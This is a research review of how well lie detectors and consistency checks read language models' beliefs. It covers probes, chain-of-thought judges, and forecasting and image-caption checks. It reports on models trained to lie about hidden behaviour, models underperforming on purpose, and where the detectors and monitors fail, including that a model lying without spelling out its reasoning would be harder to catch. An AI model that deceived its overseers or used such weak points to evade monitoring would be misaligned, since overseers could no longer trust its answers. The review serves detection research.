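Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlations between accuracy and a published capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Median accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe and 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The Did-You-Lie result is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that read only the word "yes" would score 0.75 if all liars confessed unless told not to.

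The trend also has large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, compared with 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. Part of the judge's improvement with capability may therefore come from newer models writing more for it to read.

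These results show that a detector can read something that distinguishes prompted lies from honest answers, but not that it can do so reliably. Earlier researchers reported that the Apollo method caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual words instead of whole replies. With the correct calculation, the detection rate on the role-playing data fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. At that rate, if one reply in a thousand were a lie, only about 7 per cent of the flagged replies would be lies.

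### Whether the reading carries over to new lies

The detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. The researchers asked each of these models about its hidden behaviour and about similar matters on which it should be honest. The table gives median balanced accuracy and AUROC for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. The last column is for a base model that received the gender models' instructions but not their training.

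| Detector | Accuracy, prompted trivia lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted trivia lies | AUROC, trained lies | Accuracy, prompted gender lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The drop comes from the difference between the lies in the detector's training data and the lies in the test. The researchers trained each detector separately for every organism, so an unfamiliar network can't explain the drop.

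The last column suggests two separate causes for the failures. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed even when instructions alone produced the gender lie, so they do not seem to work on this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well on the prompted version and lost accuracy only on the trained one. Its accuracy on the prompted version also suggests that it does more than recognise confessions, because the instructions told the model to keep denying its knowledge when pressed.

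The Did-You-Lie and Apollo probes have the same AUROC on trained lies. Both rank a lie above an honest answer about three quarters of the time. The Did-You-Lie probe has clearly higher balanced accuracy, but much of that difference comes from where the thresholds fall. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, which was far too strict for the Apollo probe on these models. Choosing a better threshold would require known examples of trained lies, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal would not have.

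The chain-of-thought judge reached 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had verified the beliefs by removing replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. This filtering favours a judge that reads the reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that researchers cannot use labels based on reasoning to tell a general lie detector from one that recognises only lies that the model spells out. A model that lied without writing about it would probably be much harder for the judge to catch.

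Detectors also fail to generalize to other types of lie when the lies come from prompts. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a conversation. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but the AUROC on other types was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not help. However, a detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters did work on models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, presumably because both involve pretending to be incapable.

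Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the correct answer. It then chose a wrong answer that had a star and justified it with reasons about the subject, not the star. Hopkins and colleagues counted this as a lie about its reasoning, but they point out that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, the model had no contrary belief for a detector to find.

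Probes on activations can even give inverted results. EleutherAI, an open research group, reported in a review of a lie-detection contest that all five linear probes it tested were significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Probes trained only on affirmative statements also give inverted results on negated ones.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported more favourable results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Their probes, trained on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods, detected false denials well in most of the Institute's models that the team tested. However, simply comparing how likely a model was to admit or deny the lie when asked worked about as well, so it is unclear how much the activations added.

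### Whether the reading tracks lying

A probe that separates lies from honest answers may be detecting some other difference between them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that deception probes of the Apollo type pick up spurious correlations and flag honest answers even in simple situations. They also found that the pair of instructions used in training, one for honesty and one for deception, matters a great deal. A probe that tracks lying itself should depend less on how somebody asked for the lie, so this finding is a reason for caution.

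The clearest example of such a shortcut comes from text-only detectors. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues used text embeddings to detect models that underperform on purpose. The detectors caught 89 per cent of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2 per cent when they came from the same model. They had learned to identify which model wrote the text, and could also tell apart texts from two honest models. Probes on activations could take a similar shortcut if researchers compared a model organism that lies with a base model that does not.

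The Institute's tests avoid this problem because the lies and the honest answers come from the same organism. They also control for tone. The gender models deny knowing the user's gender, which is a lie, and deny knowing the user's age or hair colour, which is true. Both answers are polite refusals that contain a negation, so a detector for denials or for the word "not" would score at chance. The topics differ, but the detectors were trained on trivia, science questions and other simple facts, so they could not have learned to associate gender with lying.

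Negation could still distort the results of such a test, because many of the lies are negated sentences, such as "I don't have any information about your gender". A probe that had learned truth only from affirmative statements could rank these lies as more truthful than honest answers. A direct check would include lies without a negation, such as "Your gender is unknown to me", and honest answers of both forms. A probe that tracks lying should classify both wordings the same way.

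### The weakest premise

The claim that readings carry over to new kinds of lie is the weakest, given current evidence. Probes, fine-tuned models and classifiers based on unrelated questions all work differently, and all have failed to carry over. Doubtful labels could explain many of the earlier failures, but the Institute's study has good evidence that its models believed the opposite of what they said, and detection still dropped sharply. This premise may also be the easiest to strengthen, because researchers can train on much more than a few facts about cities.

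Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support strong claims about a model's beliefs, such as the claim that there is at least a 95 per cent chance it does not believe it has a particular goal. They think weaker detectors could still help as one tool among several. Their tests were probably easier than real cases in one respect, because nobody had trained the models to evade the detectors. The tests also covered only two closely related base models, and the lies came from training on prompted behaviour, so they may differ from lies that a model develops by itself.

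The Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted gender model but not on the trained ones, possibly because training weakened the belief during the denial rather than hiding it from the probe. To test this, researchers could train a new probe for the user's gender on ordinary tasks such as translation, then apply it while the female and male models give the same denial, with the written reasoning removed. If the new probe still read "female" in one model and "male" in the other, the belief would still be present during the lie, and the problem would be with the Did-You-Lie probe. If it read neither, there might be no conflict inside the model at that moment for any detector to find.

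## Consistency checks from outside and inside the model

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and they have to know what the model believed when it told them. A consistency check needs neither. It compares answers, or readings of activations, that must agree if they are all correct. A disagreement proves that at least one is wrong, though not which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a formal definition. Suppose that whenever some inputs stand in a relation $R$, their correct answers must stand in a relation $S$. A model $f$ is consistent if

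$$R(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies S(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

Consistency checks can test systems whose answers people can't grade. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any person, and rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not affect its estimate of who will win. In 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

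The simplest check for a language model uses a statement $A$ and its negation:

$$v = |P(A) + P(\text{not } A) - 1|.$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that it will rain in Madrid tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 that it will not. Then $v = 0.3$. Whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 0.3, so one of them must be off by at least 0.15.

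### Steady beliefs that fail the check

The check assumes that the model understands the second question. Yoon and colleagues found that models often repeat their original answer when someone adds "not", so this is a risky assumption. Suppose a model has a steady belief $b$ that $A$ is true, but gives "not" only a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Its answer to the negated question is then a mixture of the right answer, $1-b$, and the original one:

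$$P(\text{not } A) = w(1-b) + (1-w)\,b.$$

Substituting this into the check gives

$$v = (1-w)\,|2b-1|.$$

The model's belief never changed, but the model fails the check unless $w = 1$ or $b = 0.5$. With $w = 0.5$, the violation is 0 for a belief of 0.5 and 0.45 for a belief of 0.95. Poor handling of "not" therefore looks most like inconsistency where the model is most confident, which is also where Yoon and colleagues found the most repeated answers.

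A general tendency to answer "yes" has a similar effect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether conclusions followed from premises. They paired each of 600 valid conclusions with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, which in 527 cases reversed its polarity. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, so a check on its answers would have found 527 contradictions. Yet the model could mostly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, since the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold for "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

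Testers can control for the problem with "not" by wording the opposite statement without a negation. Fluri and colleagues give the example of asking whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, then whether "less than or equal to half" will be. A model that passes with this wording but fails with "not" probably has trouble with negation, while one that fails with both has some other problem.

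Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this comparison on 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was either Y or Z, which is equivalent to "not X". Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both "X" and "not X" in 196 of 480 pairs, and its average violation was 0.293. The average violation was higher, at 0.343, with the "either Y or Z" wording, which suggests that the inconsistency isn't simply a failure to understand "not". Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had much smaller average violations of 0.064 and 0.054 for the two wordings.

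One weakness of the control is that, for 30 per cent of the "either Y or Z" questions, Qwen put more than a fifth of its probability on words other than "yes" and "no". Without those cases, the violation was 0.278, so Qwen still failed about as badly as with "not". These figures come from the probabilities Qwen gave to the first word of its answer. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers instead, the violation with "not" fell to 0.122, and the two probabilities tended to add up to more than 1 rather than less.

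### Checks on forecasters

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can mark a forecast until the outcome is known. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested 175 pairs of opposite questions about future events. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1, but they missed by more than 0.2 in 52.6 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9 per cent for GPT-4. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together, its rate fell to 2.9 per cent. The instruction did not make the forecasts steadier in general, since the rate of differences above 0.2 between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

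Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten checks and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 gives a profit of about 0.01, which is the threshold for a failure. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also has a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but it gives a profit of 0.057 because the measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

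OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the negation checks and 56 per cent of the paraphrase checks on questions from prediction markets. It failed almost as often when the rewording involved no negation, so most of its failures on negation pairs may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Anyone who reports a negation score should therefore also report a paraphrase score.

Paleka and colleagues also compared each check with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), where lower is better. Across forecasters, the negation violation correlated with the Brier score at 0.60 on the prediction-market questions, but at −0.36 on questions written from news articles. A check that $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ tracked the Brier score much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 respectively.

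*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training Qwen3-8B to forecast reduced its paraphrase violations by 33 per cent and improved its results on most other checks, but increased its negation violations by 46 per cent. Training may have made the model more confident, which by the formula above would increase the negation violation even if the model handled "not" as before. Comparing its confidence before and after training would test this.

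In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues still found substantial violations in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. The mean squared violation on negation pairs was 0.047, or a typical violation of about 0.22. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise each forecast. The table compares this method with other corrections. It reports violations for negation pairs and for sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1.

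| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The third method would change the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 for rain in Madrid to 0.55 and 0.45. It removes every violation but cannot identify which forecast was worse. The last method also removes every violation but makes the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues trained their own model without the written reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from that reasoning. The training penalised violations directly, so the low violation score describes the revised forecasts and is not evidence that GPT-5.1 has become more consistent.

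Consistency varies between models much more than accuracy does. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. For the two forecasts about rain, a trader would bet half a unit against each and make 0.15 whatever the weather. For the stock forecasts, the profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the measured inconsistency tenfold.

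*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports excellent scores for most models on questions such as whether Bitcoin will exceed 200,000 or 220,000 dollars, where the second probability must not be higher than the first. These outcomes belong to a single event, and a model that sees them together can make its probabilities consistent. Yuan's team, like Andrews and Sarkar, obtained each forecast separately, which is harder for the model but closer to how different users would ask.

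### Looking inside instead of asking again

An inside check compares readings from the activations with each other or with the model's answer. One such method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to pass the negation check. Researchers partly choose how closely the readings must agree. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), probabilities from a probe met all four of the paper's coherence conditions in at most 0.206 per cent of pairs. But the tolerance was one part in a hundred million, so nearly any noisy measurement would fail.

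It's more useful to know whether an internal reading catches errors that asking the model again would miss. *Legible Failures* compared the two on its task of matching obligations to entities. The internal score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe disagrees with the model's answer. This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC 0.065 higher than a measure of how often the same answer came up in 16 samples. Its AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of a measure of how spread out the model's output probabilities were, a difference that could be chance.

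The same paper has causal evidence that the activations the probe reads affect the model's answers. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, when the activations were shifted towards the probe's answer wherever it differed from the model's. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger advantage for a probe in detecting wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples and 0.721 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The probe's AUROC varied a lot with model size, however, and was only 0.669 on a model with 7 billion parameters.

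These comparisons are encouraging, but both papers compare the probe only with repeated sampling of the same question. A model can give the same answer every time and still contradict itself on a related question, so a negation pair or a paraphrase might have caught errors that repeated sampling missed. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which consistency checks are supposed to make unnecessary.

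A probe can also be compared with the model's own preference for one answer over another. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher. Much of what a probe finds may therefore also be available from the output probabilities.

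### What image–caption checks miss

For an image and a caption, the usual check is whether their cosine similarity in a model such as CLIP exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\cos(u, v) \geq \theta.$$

A threshold on CLIP's score can catch the caption "there is a cat" on a photograph of a dog, but it can't reliably catch a caption that names the right things and connects them wrongly. "A white dog and a black cat" scores about as high as "a black dog and a white cat" because the score barely depends on which colour belongs to which animal. A threshold that accepts the correct caption will therefore usually accept the swapped one too.

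A score threshold can work worse for negated captions. Because of CLIP's affirmation bias, the false caption "This image does not include a dog" may score higher for the photograph of the dog than the true caption "This image does not include a cat". Any threshold that accepts the true caption then also accepts the false one, and a threshold between the two scores accepts only the false one.

With a generative model, a check can avoid negation altogether by comparing an open question with a yes-or-no question. If the model answers "a meadow" when asked what the dog is lying on, it should not answer "yes" when asked whether the dog is lying on a bed. The published figures suggest that this would work quite well. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5 answered 88.6 per cent of the open questions correctly but wrongly answered "yes" to 52.0 per cent of the questions about something absent.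 If both rates apply to the same images, the two groups must overlap in at least

$$88.6 + 52.0 - 100 = 40.6$$

per cent of cases. The comparison would therefore expose at least 78 per cent of the wrong "yes" answers. It would also flag some correct ones, whenever the model got the open question wrong, and somebody would still have to judge whether two answers conflict.

### How many warnings would be right

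Kim and colleagues' absence detector checks consistency from inside the model by reading neurons in LLaVA. If the detector flags an object as absent but the model mentions it anyway, a system could warn the user. On the adversarial version of POPE, the detector catches 91.5 per cent of absent objects and wrongly flags 21.8 per cent of present ones, compared with 68.8 per cent and 9.3 per cent for LLaVA's own "no" answers.

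Half of the objects in POPE are absent, which is unlikely to be true of the objects that a model mentions in ordinary use. If a share $\pi$ of the mentioned objects is absent, and a method flags a share $r$ of the absent objects and $f$ of the present ones, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table assumes that 5 per cent of mentions are absent, so 1,000 mentions include 50 absent objects and 950 present ones.

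| Method | Absent objects flagged | Present objects flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence detector | 46 | 207 | 18% |
| LLaVA's own "no" | 34 | 88 | 28% |

If half the objects were absent, as in POPE, the same error rates would make 81 per cent of the detector's flags correct and 88 per cent of LLaVA's. When only 5 per cent are absent, the detector finds about 11 more absent objects than LLaVA's answers do, but it also raises about 119 more false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 5 per cent of the present objects while still catching as many absent ones.

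The problem extends beyond LLaVA-v1.5. In all six models that Kim and colleagues tested on adversarial POPE, a flag from the detector is weaker evidence of absence than the model's own "no". The detector may still be useful where a missed error would do serious harm and a person can review every flag, but a user who saw four false alarms for each correct one would probably start to ignore the flags.

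### Falsehoods that stay consistent

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass both the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50 per cent to every question. Real models can behave similarly. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested whether models would accept both a conclusion and its negation as following from the same premises. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of only 0.025, but it took a position on just 7.4 per cent of the 204 problems. Rejecting both is sometimes correct, because the premises may imply neither. A low violation score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often the model takes a position and how often it is right.

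Confident errors can also pass consistency checks. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that turns a model's written reasoning into a small program, changes a quantity in the question and tests whether the program predicts the model's new answer. Of the 579 wrong pieces of reasoning that the check could test, 95 passed. If a model makes the same mistake in both versions of a question, the program correctly predicts its new answer.

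Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may be true for a model that improvises its lies, but a model that gives 0.95 to "Seville is the capital of Spain" and 0.05 to "Seville is not the capital of Spain" has a consistency violation of exactly 0, whether it is lying or mistaken. Further questions, such as where the Spanish parliament meets, would reveal an inconsistency only if the model had not extended the falsehood to those answers. A probe could expose a lie if it still read "Madrid" from the activations. But if the model had learned in training that the capital was Seville, the probe's output would match the model's wrong answer.
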